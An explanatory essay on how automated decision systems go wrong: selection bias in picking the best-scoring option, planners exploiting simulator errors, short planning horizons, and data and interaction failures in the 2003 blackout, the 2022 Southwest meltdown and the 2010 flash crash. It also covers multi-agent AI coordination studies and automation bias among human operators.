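Take 100 switching plans that all truly cost €30,000. The simulator's estimate for each plan is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is €5,000. Some estimates come out too high and others too low, and the system picks the lowest. On average, that plan appears to cost about €17,500. The effect grows with the number of plans:

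| Plans compared | Average error of the winner, in standard deviations | Apparent cost of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | €30,000 |
| 3 | −0.85 | €25,750 |
| 10 | −1.54 | €22,300 |
| 100 | −2.51 | €17,500 |

Unbiasedness doesn't help because it describes an option chosen before anyone sees the estimates, whereas the system uses the estimates to choose. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. In terms of cost, let W be the option with the lowest estimate and B the one that is truly cheapest. W's estimate is no higher than B's, and W's true cost is no lower than B's. Therefore

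estimate(W) − true cost(W) ≤ estimate(B) − true cost(B)

The right-hand side averages zero because B is the same option whatever the estimates are. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or less, so the winner tends to cost more than estimated.

If all the plans really do cost the same, it doesn't matter which one the system picks. It does matter when the system compares them with an option whose cost is well known. Suppose the operator also has a routine plan that reliably costs €25,000, which is €5,000 less than the others really cost. The system would almost never recommend it, because all 100 uncertain plans would have to appear to cost more than €25,000, and the chance of that is about one in 30 million. A long list of poorly understood options can therefore prevent the system from recommending a better one that people understand well.

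The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, and the system picks the best option 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the disappointment figure from 0.22 because a simulation error had overstated how fast the curse weakens. Errors that all the options share also reduce the curse because they move every estimate in the same direction, so using the same random draws for every option helps here too.

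Solvers that adjust continuous settings, such as the output of many power plants, face the same problem when they optimise over a sample of scenarios, because they fit the settings partly to chance features of that sample. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this to overfitting in machine learning, in which a model performs well on its training data and worse on new data. A larger sample reduces the bias in the score, but according to *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), the probability that the score is too optimistic does not fall to zero.

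### Correcting the winner's score

One remedy is to re-test the winner on scenarios that weren't used to choose it. The luck that made it win doesn't carry over, so the new estimate is unbiased. In the example with 100 plans, the winner's estimated cost would rise to about €30,000, and the routine plan at €25,000 would correctly look better. The extra runs take time, and they don't show whether one of the other 99 plans was better. If the system re-tests several finalists and again picks the lowest score, a smaller bias returns. With three equally good finalists and errors of €1,000, the new winner's estimated cost would be about €850 too low.

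Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to combine each estimate with what was known before the simulation. In the simplest case, with normal distributions, this pulls the estimate V towards the prior mean m, the cost one would expect of such an option in advance:

adjusted estimate = m + w(V − m), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true costs among options of this kind, and σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The adjustment moves a noisier estimate further towards the mean. Suppose m is €30,000 and τ is €3,000. Plan A has an estimated cost of €17,500 and a σ of €5,000, so w is 0.26 and the adjusted cost is about €26,700. Plan B has an estimated cost of €20,000 and a σ of €1,000, so w is 0.9 and the adjusted cost is €21,000, which ranks it ahead of Plan A. If every option has the same prior and the same size of error, the adjustment changes the scores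 but not the ranking.

This removes the curse if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the prior comes from. A control room that has switched the same substation hundreds of times can estimate m and τ from its records. For an action nobody has tried, the prior is largely a judgement, and a bad one can keep an unusually good plan from standing out.

Correcting the winner's score is also a different task from choosing the right winner. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared methods on simulated experiments of the kind companies run to choose between versions of a product. The best method for predicting how the winner would really perform was usually cross-fitting, which picks a winner with one part of the data and scores it with another. Plain estimates predicted better when the versions differed greatly, and they were also the best guide to which version to choose,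 because they used all the data for that purpose. Corrections usually make an estimate more variable, and Berman and colleagues warn that it may then be impossible to say with confidence whether the winner beats the version already in use. A dispatcher deciding whether to depart from a routine plan has the same difficulty.

### When the search finds the simulator's mistakes

More runs reduce random error, but they can't correct a simulator that is wrong about how the world works. An error that affects every option equally doesn't change the ranking. If the simulator understates every cost by €10,000, the cheapest option still comes first. The ranking can change when the error differs between options. Suppose that 100 plans each truly cost €30,000 and there is no random error. For 5 of them, €15,000 of that cost comes from strain on equipment that the simulator doesn't model. Those five appear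 to cost only €15,000, so the system always chooses one of them. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a catalogue of errors in decision processes, points out that when options have different biases, selection favours bias as well as quality.

Searching longer can make this worse. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners that use simulators learned from data. In one task, the planner had to find a route through a door between two rooms. In each round it generated 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted scores and concentrated the next round around them. After every round, Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in the original environment. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted score kept improving. The planner found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems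 at some point during the search, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122. Some of the position labels in the simulator's training data did not match the camera images, and the failed plans exploited these errors.

The simulator's predicted cost was almost useless for telling failed plans from working ones, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping actions within the range of the training data helped only partly. It worked better to add a second small network that inferred the actions from the predicted movements, and to penalize plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. This raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, and added at most 3.1% to planning time across the tests. The problem was concentrated in seven of the thirteen combinations of simulator, task and planner, where the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that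 the planner had already solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

Reinforcement learning can build the same mistake into a policy during training. In the offline version, the software learns only from existing records, such as a control room's logs, and cannot try anything new. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces the problem to the target that a common method uses to learn the value of an action:

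target = immediate reward + γ × highest estimated value of any next action

Suppose three possible next actions are each truly worth 50, but the estimates are 40, 50 and 70. The method uses the highest estimate, 70. If the records contain no example of that action, nothing corrects the mistake. The excess of 20 then spreads to the estimates for earlier decisions, shrinking slightly at each step because later rewards are discounted by a factor γ just below 1. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) found larger errors of this kind in software that learned from fixed data than in software that kept collecting its own. In one running task for a simulated four-legged robot, however, the overestimates seemed to do less harm.

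Other results are also less worrying. *CSLE* (2026), a study of automated defence for computer networks, found that small simulator errors noticeably changed the predicted performance, but the chosen strategy remained fairly robust. *Dream-MPC* (2026) measured only small gaps between predicted and actual results in a simulated balancing task, and attributes their small size to a short planning horizon and re-planning at every step. But re-planning is not always enough. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the planner was already re-planning, and Tian and colleagues' repair still raised success from 70% to 81%.

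*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how far these errors can be avoided in principle. It proves that, across a continuous range of policies, a simulator must rank all of them exactly as reality does, score them all equally, or put at least one pair in the wrong order. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and the misordered pair may differ by a trivial amount. The paper also limits the size of the misordering. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest gap between the simulated and true probabilities of what follows an action. If one policy scores higher in simulation but the other scores higher in reality, the two differences in score cannot both exceed about H²δ, where H is the effective number of future steps that count. With δ = 0.001, this limit is 0.1 out of a possible 10 points at H = 10, but 10 out of a possible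 100 at H = 100. Planning ten times as far ahead makes the limit ten times larger as a share of the possible total.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

*RENEW* (2026) describes pessimism as the usual response to these errors in reinforcement learning. The system penalises actions that lead to situations where the simulator is uncertain. Robust optimisation applies a similar idea more generally. The system defines a set of plausible assumptions, finds each option's worst result within that set, and picks the option whose worst result is least bad.

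The robust choice can depend on which set of risks is considered plausible. If the plausible risks of switching are those in the interval from 200 simulations, its worst case is a 3.6% risk, which costs about €72,000. The gas plant costs €40,000 if its zero risk is a physical fact, so it is the robust choice. But if that zero is only a count from 200 runs, the plant's worst case is a 1.8% risk and a cost of about €77,000, so switching is again the better choice.

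Robust methods can make a plan's predicted cost more reliable. *Stochastic Optimization Approaches for an Operating Room and Anesthesiologist Scheduling Problem* (2022) compared each planning model's predicted cost for a hospital with the cost in new scenarios. In the worst cases, the plan that minimised average cost came to more than double its predicted cost. A robust model that also gave extra weight to bad outcomes had much smaller overruns. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) found that robust plans can still perform worse than predicted, and that letting the set of plausible assumptions depend on the decision reduced this gap but took more computing.

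A more reliable predicted score doesn't always mean a better result. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) point out in *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* that robust optimisation isn't guaranteed to outperform a plain average over the sampled scenarios. It may also choose an expensive precaution day after day against a danger that the simulator overestimates.

### Rare events and horizons that end too early

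A simulation can leave out the event that matters most. Suppose switching also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a wide blackout that leaves 50,000 MWh unserved. The expected loss is 50 MWh, or €500,000 at €10,000 per MWh, more than all other costs in the comparison combined. Yet there is an 82% chance that 200 random simulations would include no such blackout. If the simulator cannot represent the failure that causes it, no number of runs will reveal it, and neither will re-testing on fresh scenarios from the same simulator. A planner that treats its forecast as certain, as one flight-planning tool did, considers only one scenario.

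Engineers can add rare cases to the simulations and weight each by its probability, so that a disaster appears without counting as a common event. But someone has to think of the case first, and its probability may be little more than a guess.

A score can also leave out likely harm because the software doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose a battery holds 100 MWh at 15:00, when the price is $300 per MWh, and the price will reach $1,000 at 19:00. Software that looks only one hour ahead sells at 15:00, because it compares earning $30,000 now with earning nothing. Waiting until 19:00 would have earned $100,000 and supplied the energy when the grid most needed it.

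Something similar happened in California on 6 September 2022, during a ten-day heat wave. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, uses conventional optimisation to dispatch batteries. As demand climbed towards a record 52,061 MW, prices rose early and the software began discharging batteries too soon. Bautista Alderete, CAISO's director of market analysis, explains in the presentation *Performance of Batteries in CAISO During the 2022 Heat Wave* (2023) that the software could look only about 50 minutes ahead. The batteries' highest combined charge that day was lower than on the days before and after. Energy-Storage.news' *California's fleet of battery storage working to avert energy crisis* reports one developer's account of a 125 MW battery that was already empty when the need became more serious. CAISO avoided rotating power cuts, partly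 because other batteries still helped to meet the peak.

The heat was also rarer than the conditions in CAISO's published forecasts. According to the consultancy ICF, CAISO's assessment for that summer covered demand levels expected once in 2, 5 and 10 years. Bautista Alderete describes the temperatures up to 6 September as a 1-in-25-year event, although a 1-in-25-year temperature does not necessarily produce 1-in-25-year demand.

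CAISO already had a partial remedy, a rule that made some batteries keep a minimum charge for the hours that operators considered critical. But a battery that must hold energy for later can't supply it now. CAISO's *2022 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2023) found that in the heat wave's emergency hours, an average of about 570 MW of energy offered by batteries went unused. It suggests that much of this may have been unavailable because of limits on the batteries' charge and other constraints, including this rule. The rule expired in September 2023. CAISO's *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025) says that operators can still order batteries to hold their charge, and that owners can ask a higher price early in the day to save energy for later. In the heat wave, asking a higher price was less effective because market prices rose above the $1,000 limit on batteries' offers.

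A longer horizon would address the cause more directly. By 2025, CAISO's five-minute software planned 65 minutes ahead, and the computing load of such a large optimisation limited how much further it could look. *How long is long enough?* (2024) offers a test for whether a battery's planning horizon is long enough, but shows that a sufficient horizon may not exist. With some batteries, a horizon that is much too short can produce a loss. However, a longer horizon gives the simulator's errors more steps in which to build up, so it can include later harm and still produce a worse ranking. Another approach is to keep the horizon short and assign a value to the energy left at the end, as *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* (2026) does in its objective function, but someone must then estimate what that energy will be worth.

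### Options tested under different conditions

An option can also win because its test was easier. In the invented case, the line overloads after 15 minutes. A 10-minute simulation of waiting would end before the overload and show a cost of zero, while an hour-long simulation of switching would include the 1% risk of switching and show a cost of €21,000. Waiting would win, although on equal terms it costs €100,000. This can also happen if two options rely on forecasts from different times, or if the score ignores that one plan leaves a battery empty and another leaves it full.

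The remedy is to test every option with the same forecast, simulator and horizon, and to value what is left at the end in the same way. This can be slow, because the most accurate simulator has to run for every option. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' grid controller saves time by using a quick approximation to choose a shortlist, and then tests the shortlisted options equally. However, the approximation can wrongly reject a good option before it reaches the accurate test. Engineers can look for these mistakes afterwards by running the accurate simulator on a sample of the rejected options.

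## What happens when data fail, conditions are new or other automated systems react?

A system can compare its options thoroughly and still choose badly because its data or model is wrong. The data may still show a failed power line as connected, a storm may cause more changes than the software can process, or another automated system may respond to the first system's action in a way that nobody simulated.

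### The 2003 blackout: warning tools that stopped

On 14 August 2003, a power cut spread across parts of the northeastern and midwestern United States and Ontario, affecting about 50 million people. It began in Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). People ran that network by hand, with conventional software to warn them of problems. A regional body, the Midwest ISO (MISO), monitored FirstEnergy and its neighbours.

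MISO relied on two linked tools. A state estimator, the kind of software that PJM runs every minute, estimated the current state of the grid. A contingency analysis then used that estimate to predict what would happen if another line or power plant failed, so its predictions were reliable only if the estimate was good.

One wrong entry in its model can defeat the estimator. In an invented example, three identical lines carry a total of 900 MW, so the model predicts 300 MW on each. One line has failed, but the model still lists it as connected. The meters read 0, 450 and 450 MW, which no solution of the model can match. The software can detect the mismatch, but a faulty meter could also cause one, so a person has to find the reason.

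| Time | Event | Effect on the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's estimator produces a large error because its model lists a disconnected line as in service | MISO loses its contingency analysis |
| 13:07 | An analyst has fixed the error but forgets to turn the automatic five-minute runs back on | The tools stand idle while the analyst believes they are working |
| 13:31 | A 597 MW generating unit shuts down | FirstEnergy does not check what a further failure would do |
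| 14:02 | A line in southern Ohio touches a tree and disconnects | MISO's model misses the change, so the estimator fails again when staff restart it at about 14:40 |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls | Operators get no more alarms, and nothing tells them so |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails after taking over the stalled program | Some screens take up to 59 seconds to refresh, instead of 1 to 3 |
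| 15:05 | The first of three major FirstEnergy lines touches a tree and disconnects | Neither control room notices |
| 15:32 | The second line touches a tree and disconnects | MISO sees an overload and phones FirstEnergy |
| 15:41 | The third line touches a tree and disconnects | MISO completes a contingency analysis in the same minute |
| 16:06 | Another major line, Sammis–Star, disconnects | The failures spread out of control |

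The investigators' simulations show that the grid could have withstood any single failure until 15:05, when FirstEnergy lost a line. The rules gave the company 30 minutes to reduce the load on its lines, but its operators didn't know about the failure, and a second line failed after 26 minutes.

MISO's estimator reported an error, but FirstEnergy's system had no function to warn operators that its alarms had failed, so the control room looked the same as it would with a healthy grid. The system was still collecting valid measurements, but operators would have had to search for them screen by screen. Technicians received automatic messages about the servers and restarted one at 15:08, but they did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked. A neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 and 15:19 to report that a shared line had briefly disconnected, and FirstEnergy's operators discounted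 both calls because they had seen no alarm. At 15:42, one of the operators told the technicians, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers."

Outdated information also led people who had noticed the danger to choose the wrong remedy. At 15:35, the neighbouring utility asked for a 350 MW cut in power transfers to relieve the third line, unaware that the second had failed. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to work, and the investigators found that this one would have made little difference. In their model, disconnecting customers around Cleveland and Akron to reduce demand by 500 to 1,000 MW before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. By 15:46, the reduction would have had to be at least 1,500 MW, and it might already have been too late.

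The three lines failed because they hit overgrown trees, not because of the software. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits. The failed tools took away the operators' chance to respond. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the organisation that oversees grid reliability in North America, does not count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and instead blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. FirstEnergy's own practice supports that view. Working alarms would have shown operators that a line was out, but the company did not routinely test what the next failure would do.

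### Southwest Airlines: too many changes to process

A decision system can also fail when its data are accurate but arrive too slowly. In December 2022, a winter storm disrupted flights across the United States, and Southwest Airlines took far longer to recover than its competitors. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) reports that Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers. From 24 to 31 December, it cancelled 14,042 flights, or 72.3% of all cancellations by the ten reporting airline networks, according to the department's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2023). In December as a whole, Southwest cancelled 14.6% of its flights, compared with 2.9% at Delta and 1.8% at American.

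Southwest's chief operating officer described to the US Senate how the disruption unfolded in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Watterson, 2023). Denver and Chicago Midway, the airline's two largest stations, closed almost completely for a day or more. A quarter of its flight crews start and end their work there. Crews usually work three-day sequences of flights, so cancelling the first flight can leave the later ones without a crew. The conventional scheduling software kept running, but it could not reassign crews until staff had updated the crews' schedules, and cancellations came in faster than staff could record them.

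Suppose 400 changes arrive each hour and schedulers can record only 300. After ten hours, 1,000 changes are waiting, and clearing them would take more than three hours even if no more arrived. The software is then planning for crews who have moved and flights that have already left. A faster solver wouldn't help, because the delay comes before the solver starts. Southwest recovered by reducing the number of new changes. It cut about two-thirds of its flights from 27 to 29 December, moved crews and aircraft into position, and returned to a full schedule on 30 December.

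The storm started the disruption. In its *Final Summary and Action Plan*, Southwest Airlines (2023) lists too little winter equipment at key airports, waves of late cancellations and poor coordination between teams among the main causes. The storm affected every airline, so weather alone cannot explain why Southwest had nearly three-quarters of the cancellations in the last week of December. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the storm hit Southwest's largest stations especially hard.

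A shortage of pilots doesn't explain it either. Southwest says it was fully staffed, although ground workers had to take turns outside in the extreme cold. In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Murray (2023), the president of its pilots' union, told the same Senate hearing that 1,000 to 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers instead of flying the planes. The union negotiates against the company and had warned about its scheduling since 2014, so it has an interest in blaming management. But both sides agree that the airline had the crews and could not match them to aircraft.

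They disagree about how much of the fault lay in the software. Murray describes one program that rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews, and another that rearranged crews and could contradict the first. Murray says other airlines used the same crew program during the storm without trouble, which would put the blame on Southwest's processes. But Southwest reports that the vendor later built it and other airlines a new function for working through a backlog of broken crew schedules. That suggests the product also had a gap, which other airlines may never have been disrupted enough to discover.

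The airline had completed 99.1% of its flights in the fourth quarter before the storm. But a good record in ordinary disruptions is little guide to what happens when changes come faster than people can record them. A closer precedent was October 2021, when, according to Murray, storms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations and the same kind of scheduling breakdown.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's $140 million penalty against Southwest was for poor customer service, late notifications and slow refunds. The department closed a separate inquiry into unrealistic schedules without a finding, and no regulator ruled on the software. The department's *Consent Order* (2025) waived the last $11 million of the penalty because the airline had invested $112.4 million in its control centre, including software to help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. Southwest ranked third of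 ten airlines for punctuality in the first nine months of 2025, up from sixth in 2022. The department credits the investment, but the airline had also changed its equipment, staffing procedures and management, so the ranking cannot show how much the software helped.

### The 2010 flash crash: programs that reacted to one another

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The programs involved followed trading rules and were working largely as intended.

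At 14:32, an investment fund began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. Between 14:41 and 14:44, they began reselling them. Volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster, and the price fell by about 3% in those minutes. Other programs bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, so share prices fell too.

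By 14:45, the high-frequency traders were mostly trading with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. At 14:45:28, an automatic safeguard on the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which the E-mini began to recover. Meanwhile, many share-trading programs had stopped, as designed, because of the unusual prices. With few buyers and sellers left, some orders were matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, and a few shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

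The fund's rule treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m trades in the next minute. The program responds by selling 0.09 × m more contracts. If m is 5, each sale causes 0.45 further sales and the effect dies out. If m is 12, each sale causes 1.08 further sales and the selling keeps growing. The value of m depends on other traders' programs, so the fund could not have found it by examining its own program.

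The regulators gave the fund's sale a central role in the crash. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the sale was less than 9% of volume while it lasted and that over half of it took place while prices were rising again. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to it with large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, found it highly unlikely that these orders caused the crash, and judged the regulators' explanation consistent with the data. The dispute is mostly about which participant mattered most. The sale's small share of volume does not settle it, because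 a modest sale can have a large effect in a loop of this kind.

### Data centres that disconnect together

A similar problem has appeared on power grids. When lightning or a failed component causes a fault, protective equipment normally clears it in a fraction of a second, but the voltage dips briefly. A data centre's equipment may respond to the dip by switching to backup power. This is sensible for one data centre, but if many switch at once, the grid suddenly loses a lot of demand and has too much generation.

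NERC's *Incident Review* (2025) describes a case from July 2024 in which two simple automatic rules combined. Automatic controls repeatedly tried to reconnect a damaged line, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Equipment in nearby data centres counted the dips and switched to backup power after about three in a minute. It stayed on backup until someone reconnected it by hand. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. By the 2003 investigators' rule of thumb for the eastern grid, a loss of that size changes the frequency by less than 0.05 hertz, so the immediate danger was limited. NERC is worried because these loads are growing fast.

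NERC prepared an alert for publication on 4 May 2026. According to the draft in its *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), planning studies had failed to predict many such losses since 2022 on the eastern and Texas grids. The alert sets out seven "essential actions" for grid companies, which must report their progress but face no penalty for not carrying them out. For example, the companies should collect the voltage levels at which each site disconnects and reconnects, and study at least once a year how much sudden loss their area can withstand. They should also set up direct communication between control rooms and the sites.

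NERC issued a separate voluntary guideline in the same month. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) explains that sudden drops and rapid oscillations in demand can develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. The oscillations can come from AI data centres whose power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. The guideline recommends that grid companies prepare in advance by identifying the largest sudden loss of demand they might plausibly face and allowing for it when they schedule power plants and reserves.

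### AI agents that share a resource

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared separate AI agents with a single agent acting for everybody. The agents, built on language models, did simulated office tasks in which several users competed for a limited resource. In one task, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With the model Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not.

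Information often arrived too late, as it had in Ohio. In a task where agents placed a shared order, one user had a special request. The agent that completed the order had been sent the request in 94–99% of cases, but had it in view when completing the order in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of the failed cases succeeded with the check, compared with 46% when rerun without it.

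Central control was not always better. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Office tasks are very different from running a power grid, but Southwest's programs for aircraft and crews had the same basic arrangement as the separate agents, with each solving its own part of a shared problem.

### Why separate tests miss these failures

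Engineers often test a decision system by replaying past events. In a replay, the other participants do what they did on the day, whatever the system does now. Trading volume would have been fixed, so the fund's selling program could not have increased it, and the loop would not have appeared. A data centre's switch to backup power would also pass its own test, because it protects the computers.

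Knowing exactly how each system behaves on average may not be enough to predict what a group will do. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. In some groups, all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, while in others each saw a different one. Both arrangements used the same 24 numbers equally often, so only the grouping of the instructions differed. With a model called Sol, the agents chose one option 160 times out of 216 when they shared a number and 158 times when they did not. Yet groups with a shared number completed 5.12 jobs on average, while groups with different numbers completed 7.25. Testing the agents one at a time would have shown almost no difference between the two arrangements. The result varied by model, and one called Haiku made the same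 choice in every condition.

Joint simulation connects models of several systems so that each can respond to the others. If the models include the relevant rules, it can reveal a loop like the one in the flash crash, or show how many data centres would disconnect after a given fault. However, other organisations often hold those rules. Trading firms keep their programs secret, and in its draft alert NERC has to ask grid companies to obtain data from data centres that are not yet subject to its standards.

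The number of possible joint states also grows quickly as systems are added. Ten systems with four operating modes each can be in 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint states. Small tests may not predict how larger groups behave. In the shared-budget task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

### What drift monitoring can detect

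Drift is a change over time that makes a model less accurate, such as new equipment on a grid or a shift in how customers use power. Engineers look for it by comparing predictions with outcomes, which works well for quantities they can measure often. For example, if the average error of a demand forecast shifts by half a standard deviation, the shift equals three standard errors of the average after 36 independent comparisons. At one comparison every five minutes, that takes three hours, but it usually takes longer because neighbouring errors are usually related.

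Changes in the rate of rare events take far longer to detect. Suppose the chance that switching a substation causes a power cut has risen from 1% to 3%. If engineers investigate after four power cuts in 100 switchings, they have only about a 35% chance of noticing the change. If they wait for ten in 500, the chance is about 93%, but a control room that switches twice a week would need almost five years to collect the data. If the risk were still 1%, either rule would trigger a needless investigation 2–3% of the time.

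Operators can also monitor early signs of trouble. After the 2022 disruption, Southwest upgraded a dashboard that tracks worsening conditions and impending late cancellations, with thresholds at which staff must escalate. In a draft alert, NERC asks planners to repeat their safety studies when a data centre grows or changes its settings, which catches some changes before they cause an incident. Neither approach would give much warning of a new kind of interaction that is over in minutes, as in the flash crash.

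A monitor can also fail along with the system it watches. Most of the paper charts that recorded the state of the grid in FirstEnergy's control room took their data from the servers that had failed. While those servers were down, the paper kept moving and the pens drew straight lines at the last valid reading. The investigators found no sign that any operator noticed. A few charts had direct connections and worked all afternoon, but they mainly showed the grid's frequency, which gave no useful warning of the overloads in Ohio.

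## Can a human operator catch a bad recommendation?

Operators catch some bad recommendations, miss others and reject some good ones. Many of the misses come from automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. This can lead to an error of commission, where the operator acts on wrong advice, or an error of omission, where the operator fails to act because the system gave no warning. FirstEnergy's operators made errors of omission in 2003. Errors of commission are easier to study, because researchers can plant a wrong recommendation and count how many people accept it.

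### Thirty pilots and a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines. They were randomly split into three groups of ten, and each group used a different version of a planning tool that had no machine learning. In the simplest version, the pilot drew a route on a map and the computer calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The second version could also find the shortest route within the pilot's limits for turbulence and rain. The most automated version had all these features and also suggested its own route as soon as it detected a problem.

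In one of the four test cases, thunderstorms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain. With its standard limits of no turbulence and no rain, it proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. The storms might have grown and closed the gap, so a western route was the better choice.

| Version of the tool | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
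|---|---|---|
| Drawing only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Drawing, plus computer routes on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| The same, plus an automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an earlier report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The comparison is between four pilots and one. If the tool had made no difference and the same five pilots had chosen the eastern route anyway, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the automatic group about 15% of the time.

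Another case gives firmer evidence that the tool influenced the pilots. The computer's route passed close to the northern edge of a storm. Nine of the ten pilots in each group given computer-generated routes chose it. Of the ten pilots who could only draw their own routes, two chose it and six kept further from the storm. All these routes were reasonable, so the influence did no harm in this case.

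In the Texas case, nine of the ten pilots who received automatic suggestions worked out alternatives in detail, but four still took the poor route. Layton and colleagues recorded the pilots thinking aloud, which helps explain why. Several pilots looked at the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast at some altitudes in its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then accepted the computer's route without considering what would happen if the storms beside it moved. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

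Drawing a route made pilots look at the information they needed. They had to zoom in to choose each leg, which let them see how close the next leg came to the storm. Pilots who were given a finished route mostly checked it on a map of the whole country, where the gap between the route and the storm looked adequate.

Drawing routes by hand protected most pilots from one kind of mistake but exposed them to others. In a third case, four of the ten pilots who could only draw went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes, 19 went north. In the Texas case, one pilot drew a detour that used 24% more fuel than the western route, and another chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion from the computer.

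*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the team then repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Smith et al. (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They concluded that a suggestion made while people are still working out the problem can change how they understand the situation and compare the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

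### Imperfect advice can still help

Advice that is sometimes wrong can still improve decisions overall. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 doctors and other clinicians from six health systems. Each had limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed treatments such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians had no AI support in some cases, and in others they saw a summary of the patient's information, with or without a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy, and made some of the recommendations wrong.

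Clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with a summary and a recommendation than with no support, and they took no longer. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. However, the difference between the two kinds of support was not significant either, so the experiment cannot show that adding the recommendation caused the improvement.

Timing may explain part of the contrast with the pilots. The clinicians saw the recommendation at the end of each case, when many had already reached a provisional decision, so they could use it as a check. The automatic flight-planning tool showed its route at the start. The measurements also differed. Mastrianni and colleagues measured the average benefit of advice that was occasionally wrong, while the Texas case measured the effect of poor advice. A system can improve decisions on average even if it misleads people when it fails.

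Whether advice appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision. Combinations tended to do well where people were better than the AI on their own, presumably because those people could tell when to ignore it.

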